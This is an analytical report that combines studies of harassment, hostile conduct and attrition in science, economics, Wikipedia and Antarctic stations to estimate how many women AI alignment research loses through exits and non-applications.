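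The closest evidence on disability is still the survey of AI workplaces, in which people with a disability or chronic condition thought about leaving their employer more often than others did. An exit rate for this group would be hard to interpret even if someone measured it, since employment records would not show whether people left because their health got worse or because their employer refused to adjust their hours or equipment.

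## How much of that leaving does hostile treatment cause?

Hostile treatment probably causes a minority of women's departures from science, perhaps 5 to 20%. Nobody has measured this share directly, so the range comes from combining studies of harassment with studies of careers. This range is well below the 48% of women who gave devaluation as a reason for leaving academia in the survey by Spoon, Mendy and colleagues.

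### Why stated reasons are not enough

People explain why they left from memory. A researcher who quit after losing a grant may remember slights that someone who left for a better job would have forgotten. Most departures also have several reasons. Someone with a rude supervisor, a short contract and a good outside offer can truthfully mention all three, but might have left for the offer alone.

Unhappiness can also make people perceive more hostility. Suppose a researcher's main project fails. She takes a colleague's short reply as contempt, and a few months later she resigns because of the project. A survey would link her resignation to the colleague, although she would have left even if the colleague had been more polite.

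People can also understate the role of hostile treatment when they give their reasons for leaving. Someone who left because of it but needs a reference from her former manager has good reason to say that she left for the salary.

Even the ranking of reasons depends on how researchers and reporters group them. Salon's *Women pushed out of academic work by sexism, harassment* (2023) reported that women in the survey of American professors most often gave low salaries and sexual harassment as professional reasons for leaving, and unequal parenting work as a domestic one. The university's account of the same survey ranked workplace climate first, a broader category that included harassment.

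### Types of harassment

The National Academies' *Sexual Harassment of Women* (2018), a report by the main scientific advisers to the US government, distinguishes three types of sexual harassment. Gender harassment, the most common type, means belittling, insulting or excluding people because of their sex, for example by saying that women are bad at mathematics. Unwanted sexual attention includes persistent advances, groping and assault. Sexual coercion means making a job, grade or other benefit depend on sex. The report found that more than half of women faculty and staff, and 20 to 50% of women students, encounter sexually harassing conduct.

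A survey of Danish doctoral students showed a similar pattern, according to Times Higher Education's *Sexual harassment of PhDs linked to academia’s ‘leaky pipeline’* (2024). Of the women, 37% had experienced remarks that degraded, objectified or excluded them because of their sex, and 32% had experienced malicious sexual comments, gestures or exposure. Almost a quarter reported unwanted physical contact, attempts at it, or coercion.

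A field can lose more people to everyday put-downs than to assault, even though put-downs harm each person less. Suppose that out of 1,000 women, 10 are assaulted and 20% of them leave because of it, while 400 experience put-downs and 2% of them leave as a result. The field would lose two women to assault and eight to put-downs.

Surveys that ask only about "sexual harassment" miss many cases because people often do not use that term for what happened to them. *The Scarring Effects of Workplace Sexual Harassment* (Chikhale, Duncombe and Larsen, 2025) uses a Danish survey in which 4.5% of women said they had been exposed to sexual harassment in the past year. The rate for Denmark in a European survey was 10%.

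### Changing jobs after harassment

The best general evidence that harassment makes people leave comes from Sweden. *Sexual harassment leads to economic inequality* (Rickne and Folke, 2024) linked about 40,000 answers to a government survey from 1999 to 2007 with official employment records. The survey asked about unwelcome sexual advances and remarks, and about degrading acts based on a person's sex, in the previous 12 months. People who reported either were about 5 percentage points more likely than others to have changed workplaces within three years, an increase of about 20% over the average for women and 15% for men.

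Most of the difference remained when Rickne and Folke compared people of the same age and occupation whose workplaces had the same share of men. But a workplace that tolerates harassment may also be badly managed in other ways, and some of these people may have left for that reason. The survey could also miss people who resigned soon after an incident, which would make the effect look too small.

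Women who moved after harassment tended to go to workplaces with lower pay and more female colleagues. Chikhale and colleagues followed Danish private-sector workers and found that their earnings fell by about 6% after harassment, and by about twice as much among those who changed employers. The losses came from moves to lower-paying firms, not from unemployment or moves to lower-level occupations.

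If alignment researchers respond the same way, many will move to another lab or university and stay in the field. But because the field has so few employers, a researcher who wants to get away from a harasser is more likely to have to leave alignment altogether.

Alignment's mostly male workforce is another reason for concern. In Swedish workplaces where men were 10% of staff, about 5% of women reported harassment over a year, compared with 25% where men were 90% of staff. Men were also at higher risk where they were the minority. The data are about two decades old and cover every kind of work, so 25% is only a rough guide to what women in the most heavily male parts of alignment research might experience.

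### Harassment that people only hear about

Rickne and Folke also tested whether stories of harassment put people off taking a job. They asked 3,987 employed Swedes to choose between two invented job offers at a time, which varied at random in pay, influence over working hours, scope for developing the work, and work environment. Some offers described an incident of harassment without calling it harassment.

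On average, an incident deterred people as much as a 10% pay cut. The effect was equivalent to a 17% cut when the victim was of the respondent's own sex and 6% otherwise. Groping deterred people no more than a colleague who kept discussing his sex life or staff who thought one sex was less suited to the job. FREE Policy Briefs' *Discrimination in Work Conditions* (2026) notes that people in earlier studies put a similar value on flexible hours and working from home.

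These choices were hypothetical, and real applicants often know little about an employer's conduct. However, more than two-thirds of respondents knew of at least one case of harassment in their industry.

### Violence between colleagues in Finland

Severe cases of hostile treatment affect women who were not involved in them. *Violence Against Women at Work*, by Adams-Prassl, Huttunen and colleagues, linked every Finnish police report from 2006 to 2019 to employment records and found more than 4,600 cases of violence between people who worked at the same site. The study compared the employment of victims and attackers with that of similar people who had no such incident, over the five years before and after the violence.

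| Type of case | Change in victims' employment rate | Change in attackers' employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Man attacks woman | −9.1 points | −7.1 points |
| Man attacks man | −7.5 points | −12.3 points |

Men who attacked male colleagues lost more work than their victims did. This was not true of men who attacked women, though the difference between attacker and victim in those cases could be due to chance. Power explains part of this pattern, because women were more likely than men to be attacked by a manager. When a manager attacked a woman, her employment fell by 7 points more than that of other female victims, and his fell by 6 points less than that of other attackers.

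After a man attacked a female colleague, women's share of the firm's workforce fell by more than 2 percentage points within five years. It still fell when Adams-Prassl and colleagues excluded the victim and the attacker. The clearest cause was that fewer of the new hires were women. More of the people leaving were women too, but that increase was small enough to be chance. Employees' attacks on people outside the firm had no such effect, so the presence of a violent man does not explain the decline. The records don't show whether women stopped applying or firms became less willing to hire them.

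The fall occurred only at firms with relatively few women among the top fifth of earners, which the study calls male-managed. Women made up about 24% of employees at these firms before the attack, and their share fell by almost 6 percentage points. At firms with more women in the top fifth, women's share of employees did not measurably change, and attackers were more likely to lose their jobs. Whether or not a firm was male-managed, women's share fell less when the attacker lost their job.

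Female-managed firms may differ from others in ways the records don't show, so replacing a male manager with a woman might not have the same effect. However, the results changed little after adjusting for firm size, pay, and the staff's age, tenure and share of women.

Police learn of only about a tenth of assaults in Finland, and most hostile treatment at work is not a crime. Job losses among victims are therefore a poor guide to the effects of interruptions or insults. Job losses among other women are more relevant to alignment, because a count of victims who leave would not include them.

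### Harassment and careers in science

The Danish survey of doctoral students, combined with employment records, links workplace climate with women's careers in research. Women were 14 percentage points more likely to remain in academia in the year they finished if fewer than a quarter of people in their workplace had experienced sexist incidents than if more than three-quarters had.

Comparing workplaces reduces the bias from unhappy people noticing more hostility, because one gloomy respondent has little effect on a department's average. But University Post's *One in every three female PhD students in Denmark faces sexism* reports that only 5,587 of the 15,040 people invited took part. Rune Vammen Lesner, who co-wrote the study, could not say whether women had left because their workplaces were unpleasant or because employers discriminated against them. Both would count as losses from hostile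 treatment, but they call for different remedies.

Comparing victims of harassment with other women in the same workplace can hide the damage harassment does. *Sexual Harassment and Women's Academic Careers* (Folke, Rickne and Lesner, 2025) studied nine cohorts of Danish doctoral students and found that women did worse relative to men in workplaces with more harassment, whether or not they were victims. Within those workplaces, however, victims did better in the short term than other women.

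Their explanation is that activities that help a woman's career also bring her into contact with senior men who might harass her. In alignment, a woman who goes to every retreat and dinner may get both more job offers and more unwanted advances than one who stays at home. *Sexual Harassment of Women Leaders* (Folke, Rickne and colleagues, 2020) found a related pattern in the United States, Japan and Sweden, where women supervisors were 30 to 100% more likely than other women employees to have been sexually harassed in the past year. The victims in a field could therefore have better careers than other women in it, even though harassment is driving women out.

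Undergraduates also leave subjects after sexual misconduct by professors. Cohodes and Leu (2025), in *The Consequences of Faculty Sexual Misconduct*, tracked degrees awarded in American university departments before and after incidents that the media or court cases had verified. Four years after an incident, the number of degrees in the professor's field was 3.4% lower than it would otherwise have been. The sample covered 499 cases at 287 institutions, according to WIA Report's *How Faculty Sexual Misconduct Impacts Degree Completion Rates for Students* (2025).

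The fall was 7% for incidents after 2015, which Cohodes and Leu attribute to the #MeToo movement. This fits the Swedish experiment, since people can only avoid misconduct they have heard about. But the estimate combines the effects of the misconduct, the publicity and, in some cases, the loss of a teacher. Undergraduates can also change subjects more easily than someone who has spent five years learning to do alignment research.

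### What happens to accused scientists

A field may also lose the person responsible. *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research* (Widmann, Rose and Chugunova, 2023) studied 212 scientists at American research universities whose cases had become public and led to a finding, resignation, settlement or similar outcome. Among the 113 with traceable later careers, 43.4% stopped publishing, compared with 24.8% of similar scientists. The accused had first published almost 25 years earlier on average, so many of them were senior researchers, who are the hardest to replace.

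After the allegations, citations of the accused scientists' earlier work fell by about 5% among other scientists and 29% among former co-authors. They did not fall measurably in a group of mostly male fields that included computer science. Alignment researchers may therefore keep using an offender's work much as before, even if his employer dismisses him.

No study has compared the research lost when an offender leaves with the research lost when he stays. The Finnish results suggest that keeping him leads other staff to leave, a loss that an employer would miss if it looked only at his publications.

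### The climate-attributable share of exits

The climate-attributable share is the proportion of a group's exits that would not have happened if nobody in the group had experienced hostile treatment. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many deaths smoking causes:

share = p(R − 1) ÷ [1 + p(R − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of the group that experiences hostile treatment, and R is how many times more likely those people are to leave because of it. If R is 1, the treatment causes no exits, so the share is zero.

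Suppose a field has 1,000 women, and 250 of them experience hostile treatment (p = 0.25). In a year, 10% of the other 750 leave, which is 75 women. If women who experience hostile treatment are 1.2 times as likely to leave (R = 1.2), 12% of the 250 leave, which is 30 women. Without the hostility, only 25 of them would have left, so it caused 5 of the 105 exits, or about 5%. These values of p and R are close to those for women in the Swedish workplaces with the highest share of men, although R there refers to changing workplaces within three years.

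The answer depends heavily on both numbers:

| Proportion treated badly (p) | R = 1.2 | R = 1.5 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 25% | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 9% | 20% | 33% |

The formula can also test how plausible the stated reasons are. In the survey of American professors, 38% of women described devaluation. For devaluation to cause 48% of women's exits, R would have to be about 3.4. When the researchers later checked who had left, 45% of the women who had gone had described devaluation. That implies an R of only about 1.3, with devaluation causing about 11% of women's exits. But so few women had left by then that the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than a third.

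The share is probably higher in the worst workplaces. Suppose that 70% of women in the most sexist Danish departments left academia after their doctorates, and that sexism caused the whole 14-point difference from the least sexist departments. Sexism would then account for a fifth of women's exits from the most sexist departments.

Even if hostile treatment causes only a small share of exits, it could explain most of the gap between women's and men's exit rates. In male-dominated Swedish workplaces, about 3% of men and up to 25% of women reported harassment. If harassment raised each sex's exits by as much as it raised job changes in Sweden, and nothing else differed between them, women would leave at about 1.05 times the rate of men. Among American assistant professors, the ratio was 1.06. The match may be a coincidence, but a ratio close to 1 does not rule out harassment as the main cause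 of the gap.

All these estimates are too low if hostile treatment also drives out people who only witness it and p does not include them, and too high if R includes the effects of other problems in the same workplaces. They also leave out everyone who never joined.

### Pay, parenthood and job insecurity

Pay probably causes more departures than harassment does, because it affects everyone. In the Swedish experiment, news that a woman had been harassed put women off a job about as much as a 17% pay cut. An offer of 25% more pay from a rival employer would therefore be a stronger reason to move than one such story. But pay is a weaker explanation for why women leave more often than men, because the adjusted pay gap among American academics is small.

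Parenthood may explain more of the difference between women's and men's exit rates, as it did in Kahn and Ginther's study of American engineers. Alignment researchers are mostly young, so parenthood has probably caused few exits so far, but it will matter more as they get older. Parenthood does not easily explain why Danish women left the more sexist departments more often, unless those departments were also harder places to be a parent.

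Insecure jobs push out both men and women, and they can make harassment worse. Lesner listed insecurity among the risk factors for harassment in universities, along with hierarchy, small working groups and fierce competition for posts. All of these are common in alignment research. A researcher on a one-year grant who is treated badly can leave by not applying for another, and nobody will record a resignation.

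The shares of departures attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%, because some departures have more than one cause. Suppose a researcher would stay under a hostile supervisor if she had a permanent job, and would stay on a short contract if her supervisor were decent. She has both problems and leaves. Either better treatment or a longer contract would have kept her, so her departure counts toward both causes. An employer that cannot quickly replace the supervisor might still be able to offer her a longer contract.

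## What did hostile conduct do in economics, on Wikipedia and at Antarctic stations?

Hostile conduct appears to have made many economists keep quiet and avoid certain jobs, and Wikipedia editors who received abuse later contributed less. At American research stations in Antarctica, most women reported harassment or assault, but no published count exists of those who never went back. Each setting has something in common with alignment research. Economics has a small elite and a combative style of debate, Wikipedia depends on volunteers who deal with each other online, and Antarctic staff live where they work.

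### What economists report

The American Economic Association (AEA), the main professional body for economists in the United States, has surveyed its current and former members twice. *EEA Professional Climate Survey Report* (Lee, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar survey of current and former members of the European Economic Association (EEA). University departments also passed the survey on to their staff and students. More than a third of respondents worked in Germany.

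| Survey | Replies | Men satisfied with the climate in economics | Women satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEA, 2018–19 | 10,406 | 40% | 20% |
| AEA, 2023 | Under 5,000 | 39% | 17% |
| EEA, 2024 | 861 | 31% | 15% |

In all three surveys, women were about half as likely as men to be satisfied. The reported levels understate satisfaction because they include only people who agreed or strongly agreed that they were satisfied, not those who "somewhat" agreed. The average European answer was 3.85 on a six-point scale, which is slightly positive.

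The questions about avoidance are more useful for estimating exclusion. In *AEA Professional Climate Survey*, Allgood, Badgett and colleagues (2019) asked people what they had done over the previous ten years to avoid harassment, discrimination or disrespect from other economists. Nearly a quarter of women had not applied for a particular job or had turned one down, compared with 12% of men. For the same reason, 46% of women and 18% of men had kept silent at a conference or seminar. These figures are not exit rates, because a woman who avoids one department can still work in another, but few surveys in any field cover jobs that people did not take.

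Of the women under 35, 17% had ruled out a graduate school because of how they expected people there to treat them, compared with 5% of women aged 55 and over. But the question covered only the previous ten years, when hardly any of the older women would have been applying to graduate schools, so the difference is weak evidence about whether the problem has grown.

Over the same ten years, 23% of women had received persistent romantic or sexual advances from another economist or an economics student. Another economist or student had tried to sexually assault 6% of women and had assaulted 2%. Many told no one in authority. After a fellow student tried to assault her, one woman hesitated to report it because the field was very small and word would get around. Alignment research is far smaller, so someone in it would have more reason to worry about this.

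About 23% of the people invited to the 2018–19 survey replied. If women replied at that rate, and no woman who didn't reply had experienced an attempted assault, the true share of women who had would be about 1.4% instead of 6%. Allgood and colleagues checked for bias by comparing early and late replies, and found almost the same average climate score on the first day as after the fifth reminder. This is only mildly reassuring, since people who answer after five reminders may still differ from those who never answer. The 2023 survey had a response rate below 10%, so its results are less reliable.

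### Other groups and opinions in economics

*AEA 2023 Professional Climate Survey Report*, by Bowen, Buckles and colleagues, has some of the best evidence on sexual orientation. It found that 23% of LGBT economists had avoided a particular job in the previous five years because of the treatment they expected, compared with 11% of others. It also found that 22% had dropped or never started research in some field, compared with 13% of others, so people can abandon a topic while staying in the profession.

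Surveys that measure only satisfaction can miss discrimination. In 2018–19, 47% of Black economists said they had experienced racial discrimination in the profession, compared with 4% of white economists. Yet in 2023, Black economists were more likely than others to be satisfied with the profession's climate (42% compared with 32%), though fewer than 200 Black economists replied, so this difference is uncertain.

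Economists with different politics showed a similar contrast. Half of social conservatives were satisfied with the climate, compared with 27% of social liberals. But 31% of the conservatives had withheld a question, idea or view at work in the previous five years to avoid harassment or poor treatment, compared with 23% of the liberals. Alignment researchers are mostly progressive, and those with minority opinions might also be content with their field while keeping some views to themselves.

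Many economists also complained about elitism, although the survey had no question about it. About 15% of the 665 written comments on the association's policies raised the subject. Some said the university where an economist earned a doctorate mattered more than sex or race.

### Questions in economics seminars

Economists often interrupt speakers during seminars. For *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars* (2022), Dupas, Modestino and colleagues recruited 77 volunteers, mostly graduate students, who recorded every exchange at 460 talks in early 2019. Audiences asked about 26 questions at a regular seminar and 35 at a job talk, where a candidate presents research to a department that may hire them.

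Women received 3.8 more questions per talk than men. The gap fell to 2.4 after adjusting for the seminar series, research field, speaker's university and other factors. Women also received about 0.5 more patronising, disruptive, demeaning or hostile questions per talk, and men asked roughly three-quarters of these extra questions.

The volunteers knew the speaker's sex, and many probably cared about gender equality more than their peers did. But when two of them recorded the same talk, their question counts agreed closely, and male and female volunteers found similar gaps. Counting questions is easier than judging their tone, so the result on hostility is less certain.

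In *Madam Speaker*, Simonsohn (2021) questioned whether the extra questions harmed women. Men were two to three times as likely as women to receive very few questions, which could mean that audiences were less interested in the men's talks. Women received only about one more openly hostile question than men for every ten talks. One of the researchers replied that they took no position on the ideal number of questions and had shown only that audiences were not blind to gender.

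Later data strengthened the case that women receive worse treatment. *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Handlan and colleagues, 2026) covered thousands of talks, using both human judgment and audio software. Within the same seminar series, audiences interrupted women more often than men, made more negative interruptions and cut women off mid-sentence more often. The European University Institute's *Seminar dynamics, perceptions and gender at the EUI Economics Department* (2026) puts the gaps at 10% more questions for women overall and 44% more with a negative tone.

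The institute's researchers recorded 72 seminars in their department in 2025 and found no such gap. Women and men received similar numbers of questions, and only 2.4% of all questions were negative. But there were only about 34 negative questions, too few to rule out a gap as large as the American one.

Junior researchers at the institute thought the seminars were more hostile than the recordings suggested, and 61% said in a survey that they often observed negative questions. The two findings may be compatible, since 2.4% works out at about one negative question every two seminars, which someone who attended every week might call often. Women and men disagreed more sharply about who received such questions, with 80% of women and 33% of men thinking that female speakers were more likely to be patronised.

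Women in the audience asked fewer questions than men, whoever was speaking, so speakers heard fewer of their ideas. Men asked 15.9 questions per seminar and women 3.5, and the average man asked more than twice as many as the average woman. The study could not establish whether fear of a hostile response, lack of confidence or the way seminars were run explained the gap.

None of these studies followed speakers to see who left. The closest evidence on careers comes from interviews with economics departments, which Dupas and colleagues cite in the 2022 version of their paper. Departments where women had better outcomes relative to men reported less aggressive seminars. Those departments may also have had better managers or hired more women, so the gentler seminars may not explain the better outcomes.

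### Women's share of economics since the first survey

The AEA published its first results in 2019, and they do not appear to have driven women away from economics. CSWEP (2026), the association's committee on the status of women, collects figures from departments each year. These are women's shares in American departments that grant doctorates:

| Stage | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students | 33.1% | 38.5% | 36.5% |
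| New doctorates | 31.9% | 33.0% | 35.5% |
| Assistant professors | 28.6% | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Associate professors | 26.0% | 28.0% | 29.7% |
| Full professors | 14.0% | 15.5% | 21.1% |

Women's share rose at every stage, though among first-year students it peaked in 2021. The number of women starting doctorates fell from 474 in 2018 to 392 in 2025, but their share rose because the number of men fell faster, from roughly 960 to 680.

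Part of the rise in women among full professors may not be real. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of female full professors at the top 20 departments rose from 85 to 115, but the top ten of those departments gained only one. A change in how some departments reported their staff seems a more likely cause than many promotions in a single year.

CSWEP also compares each class of doctoral students with the professors who come from it. Women's share fell between the doctorate and the tenure decision in earlier classes, but no longer does in recent ones. Women's satisfaction remained about half of men's over the same period, so a field can keep more of its women without becoming much more pleasant for them. Better hiring, mentoring and other support may have made up for a poor climate, and more women might have entered or stayed if the climate had improved too.

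Members' impressions of whether the climate had changed conflicted with the survey averages. In 2023, 41% said they were more satisfied than five years earlier and 23% less satisfied, yet the share who were satisfied had fallen from 34% to 32%. The people who replied in 2023 were about three years older on average, and economists who had left in disgust were unlikely to answer. Respondents may also have remembered the past as worse than it was.

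*Same as It Ever Was* (Ginther, Kahn and Milakhina, 2025) used records from 2009 to 2022 and found that women in economics departments were much less likely than men to be promoted, even after accounting for productivity. There was no such gap in promotion to associate professor among economists in other departments. This suggests that something about economics departments holds women back, although the women who choose to work elsewhere may differ in other ways.

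### How far economics resembles alignment research

An economist who dislikes one department can move to another department, a central bank, a government agency or a company and remain an economist. Alignment researchers have fewer employers to choose from, so the recent retention of women in economics may be too optimistic a guide to retention in alignment research.

Seminars probably matter less in alignment research than in economics. A single job talk can decide whether an economics department hires someone, while alignment employers rely more on references, so a hostile supervisor may do more damage in alignment than a hostile audience. There is no comparable count of questions at alignment talks, but a few volunteers could make one at the next conference.

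### Toxic comments on Wikipedia

Wikipedia shows how much work can be lost to abuse when people are free to stop at any time. The study *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* analysed 57 million comments on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million editors, across six language editions. It used software to identify toxic comments, then compared editors' activity before and after they received one.

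Editors attract more comments when they are unusually active, and most would slow down afterwards anyway, so the study compared editors who had received a toxic comment with similarly active editors who had received an ordinary one. In the short term, a toxic comment was associated with a loss of 0.5 to 2 more active days per editor than an ordinary comment. Editors who received one were also more likely to stop editing altogether.

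English Wikipedia has more than 120,000 active editors. If a tenth of them received one toxic comment in a year, the short-term loss would be 6,000 to 24,000 active days. An active day can consist of correcting one comma, so these are not equivalent to days of full-time work. Permanent departures could matter more, especially if experienced editors leave.

The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the comment from the effect of the quarrel around it. Suppose two editors keep reversing each other's changes to an article, and one insults the other. The insulted editor may leave because of the insult, or because he has lost the argument and sees no point in continuing. An editor who breaks the rules may also attract abuse shortly before administrators block him. Matching editors by their past activity does not remove these differences.

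Most alignment researchers have stronger reasons to stay than Wikipedia editors do, such as a salary, colleagues and sometimes a visa. If 60 researchers each lost two working days to a toxic comment, the field would lose about half a person-year, much less than if one of them left for good. Newcomers who publish alignment research online in their spare time are more like Wikipedia editors, because they can stop just as easily.

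### Harassment at Antarctic stations

The US National Science Foundation runs its Antarctic stations largely through contractors. In 2022 it published an assessment of sexual harassment and assault there, based on interviews, group discussions and a survey. Of the women surveyed, 59% said they had experienced harassment or assault in Antarctica, and 72% said sexual harassment was a problem in the community. These figures cover everything from offensive remarks to assault, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part.

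Staff at Antarctic stations often did not trust their employers to deal with complaints, and they feared retaliation or losing the chance to return. Many worked for subcontractors on seasonal contracts, so an employer could simply not rehire someone who complained. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that one woman had to work alongside a man again after she complained that he had groped her, and that another lost her job after telling her employer about a sexual assault.

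The NSF set up a complaints office and a 24-hour helpline, and provided a confidential advocate for victims. It also required its main contractor to report sexual assaults to it immediately, so that reports no longer stopped with the employer. In 2023 the bars at McMurdo, the largest station, stopped serving alcohol, though staff could still buy it to drink elsewhere.

It is unclear how these changes affected participation. The assessment did not follow people over time, and no published exit rate shows whether women became more likely to return after the reforms. Such a rate is hard to calculate because the work is seasonal and many people choose to go to Antarctica only once.

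The 59% figure cannot serve as an estimate for alignment research. Antarctic stations resemble residential fellowships and shared houses in AI circles, but an alignment fellow in London or Berkeley can leave the same evening, call the police or stay with a friend, while someone at McMurdo in winter may wait weeks or months for a flight. Antarctic staff also include many cooks, mechanics and other support workers, whose careers do not depend on references from a few senior researchers.

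## How many alignment researchers could be lost this way?

If women leave alignment research slightly more often than men, as they do in most sciences, the field loses about one extra woman a year, or about 12 if they leave twice as often. People who never apply are harder to count. Popular programmes fill their places anyway, so their absence mostly lowers the quality of those selected.

### Extra exits in a year

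Extra exits are the departures that would not happen if a group left at the same rate as everyone else. A simple model needs four numbers:

extra exits a year = researchers × share in the group × normal exit rate × (exit ratio − 1)

If the field has 600 researchers, as in the 2025 headcount, and 20% are women, as among MATS scholars in winter 2023–24, then it has 120 women. If 10% of men leave each year and women leave at the same rate, 12 women would leave in a year. An exit ratio of 1.1, meaning that women leave at 1.1 times the men's rate, would add 1.2 women to that number. A ratio of 1.5 would add 6, and a ratio of 2 would add 12.

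The lowest of these ratios has the most support, because most estimates from science lie between 1.03 and 1.2. With a longer follow-up, *Survivors in science* (2025) reports that 29.4% of women and 33.6% of men were still publishing after 19 years, which implies a ratio of about 1.12. A ratio of 1.5 or 2 would mean that alignment research is much worse at keeping women than science in general is.

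Evidence from other workplaces suggests that hostile treatment causes 5 to 20% of women's exits. If the same is true in alignment research and 13 women leave in a year, hostile treatment drives out about one to three of them. This estimate is different from the number of extra exits.

Small annual losses add up, though more slowly than simple multiplication suggests, because each departure leaves fewer women who could leave later. Suppose 12 women join every year, just enough to keep the number at 120 if they leave at the normal rate:

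| Exit ratio | Women after five years | Women in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 1.1 | 115 | 109 |
| 1.5 | 98 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 |

The result for a ratio of 1.1 is close to what happened in universities. LaBerge and colleagues estimated a loss of 1.35 percentage points for STEM faculty over nine years, which would be eight women in a field of 600. The model gives seven over the same period. The match is partly luck, since professors leave less often than the model assumes.

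### Is a 10% exit rate realistic?

It is plausible that 10% of alignment researchers leave each year, but that may be too high. The figures for MATS alumni imply that 4 to 7% leave each year, under certain assumptions about when they left. Scientists who first published in 2010 stopped publishing at an average rate of about 9% a year.

Exit rates also vary widely within a single discipline. Kwiek and Szymula found that 42% of women in medical research in Germany were still publishing after ten years, compared with 72% in Portugal, which implies annual exit rates of about 8% and 3%. This gap is much larger than the one between men and women in most fields, so it would be risky to estimate alignment's exit rate from any one branch of academia.

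Staff retention at AI companies offers a rough check. Fortune (2025) published figures from SignalFire, an investment firm, on employees hired over the previous two years. Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. If all of these people had joined two years earlier, between 11% and 18% would have left each year. Many must have joined more recently, so the true rates were probably higher.

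Attrition can also be estimated from hiring and growth. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported data from the firm Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 of them for every one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. Research and engineering staff had been growing by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Dividing each growth rate by the hiring ratio minus one gives leavers as a share of staff at the start of the year, which is about 21% for OpenAI and 7% for Anthropic. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates are averages since 2022.

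All of these people left an employer, and many stayed in AI. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind over a year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the same share of departing safety staff moved between these companies, and all of them kept working on safety, a company could lose 20% of its safety staff in a year while at most 8% left the field. But a safety researcher who joins a rival to build products has left alignment research, and these data would not show it.

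### Does leaving explain nine men for every woman?

AE Studio's 2024 survey found about nine men for every woman in alignment research. Attrition could produce that ratio only if women's exit rate exceeded men's by far more than it does in other sciences.

In a field of constant size, each group grows or shrinks until as many people join as leave. If men and women join in equal numbers and women leave at twice the rate, there will eventually be two men for every woman. In general, the long-run ratio of men to women equals their ratio among newcomers multiplied by the ratio of women's exit rate to men's.

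Among MATS applicants in summer 2026, 31% were women, or 2.2 men for every woman. If newcomers to the field have the same ratio, the exit ratio would have to be about 4 to reach nine men for every woman. In winter 2023–24, 18% of MATS applicants were women, or 4.6 men for every woman, which would require an exit ratio of about 2. The older intake is the fairer comparison, because people who applied in 2026 could not have answered a survey in 2024.

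But alignment research has been growing by about 21% a year, and in a growing field more people are recent arrivals who have had little time to leave. The mix therefore stays closer to the mix at entry:

men per woman = men per woman at entry × (women's exit rate + growth rate) ÷ (men's exit rate + growth rate)

With 4.6 men for every woman at entry and 10% of men leaving each year, the field would settle at these ratios:

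| Exit ratio | Men per woman, constant size | Men per woman, growing 21% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 9.1 |

For the growing field to have nine men for every woman, women would have to leave at four times men's rate, or about 40% a year. If 31% of newcomers were women, women would have to leave at more than ten times men's rate. That is practically impossible, because more women would have to leave each year than were in the field when the year began.

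A mostly male early workforce explains the survey result more easily than a difference in leaving rates. If only 5% of the field's 300 researchers in 2022 were women, 18% of later arrivals were women, and men and women left at the same rate, the field would have had about eight men for every woman by 2024. The 5% is a guess, since nobody seems to have counted the women in the field in 2022, but the calculation shows that the ratio can be very uneven even when men and women leave at the same rate.

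If AE Studio's small sample had included five more women, the exit ratio needed in a growing field would also have been just under 2 instead of 4. The survey therefore provides little evidence of a large gap in exit rates, though it cannot rule one out.

Hiring is likely to change women's share of the field faster than leaving does. LaBerge and colleagues separated the two effects by estimating how women's share would change in a year if people only left or only joined. In the earlier example of a field of 600 people, with 120 women and an exit ratio of 1.5, 18 women and 48 men leave in a year, which lowers women's share from 20% to 19.1%. To grow by 21%, the field has to hire 192 people. If 31% of them are women, hiring on its own raises women's share to 22.7%. The gain is three times the loss, even with an exit ratio well above those in most sciences. In the American data, hiring had the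 larger effect in 90% of academic fields.

This holds only if women make up the same share of people hired into paid jobs as they do of fellowship applicants. If 20% of hires were women, hiring would not change women's share of the workforce, and their higher rate of leaving would slowly lower it.

### People who never apply

A popular programme stays the same size even when some able people don't apply. In summer 2026, MATS received 2,210 completed applications, and mentors' teams ranked 189 people for 126 offers. If a random tenth of the applicants had not applied, the teams would have ranked about 170 people, still well above 126.

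Fellowships that cannot fill their places do lose researchers. Suppose a fellowship has room for 40 people but finds only 27 who are good enough. If a tenth of its potential applicants stayed away, it would otherwise have found 30, so it has lost three fellows.

At MATS, the loss is in the quality of the fellows. If the 2,210 applicants were 90% of the full pool, about 246 people never applied. If those people were as good on average as the applicants, MATS had to accept some slightly weaker candidates to fill its 120 places.

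How much that matters depends on how talent is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution and MATS always picks the best people, the average fellow would have been 2.07 standard deviations above the mean of the full pool. With a tenth of the pool missing, the average is 2.03, a difference too small to notice in one cohort.

The loss is much larger if a few people produce most of the results. If output follows a Pareto law with an exponent of 1.5, the number of people above a given level of output falls by about 65% each time that level doubles, and the top tenth of people produce 46% of the total. Losing a tenth of the pool at random then lowers the average output of the 120 fellows by about 7%, equivalent to losing eight average fellows from every cohort. With three cohorts a year, that would be 24 fellows, four times the extra exits at a ratio of 1.5.

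| Share of the full pool that never applied | Loss if talent is normal (standard deviations) | Loss in output under the Pareto law |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 20% | 0.09 | 14% |

A tenth is probably too high an estimate of the effect of a hostile climate on women alone. If all 246 missing applicants were women, about a quarter of the women who might have applied would have stayed away. A similar share of women in economics had avoided at least one job, but that was over ten years, and they may still have applied for others. If 5% of women stayed away from MATS, the full pool would be less than 2% larger than the actual one, and the losses would be close to those in the first row of the table.

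This stage still deserves attention because, as *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties* notes, women in universities seem to lose more ground by not applying for faculty posts than during selection. It is unknown how much of that comes from fear of bad treatment.

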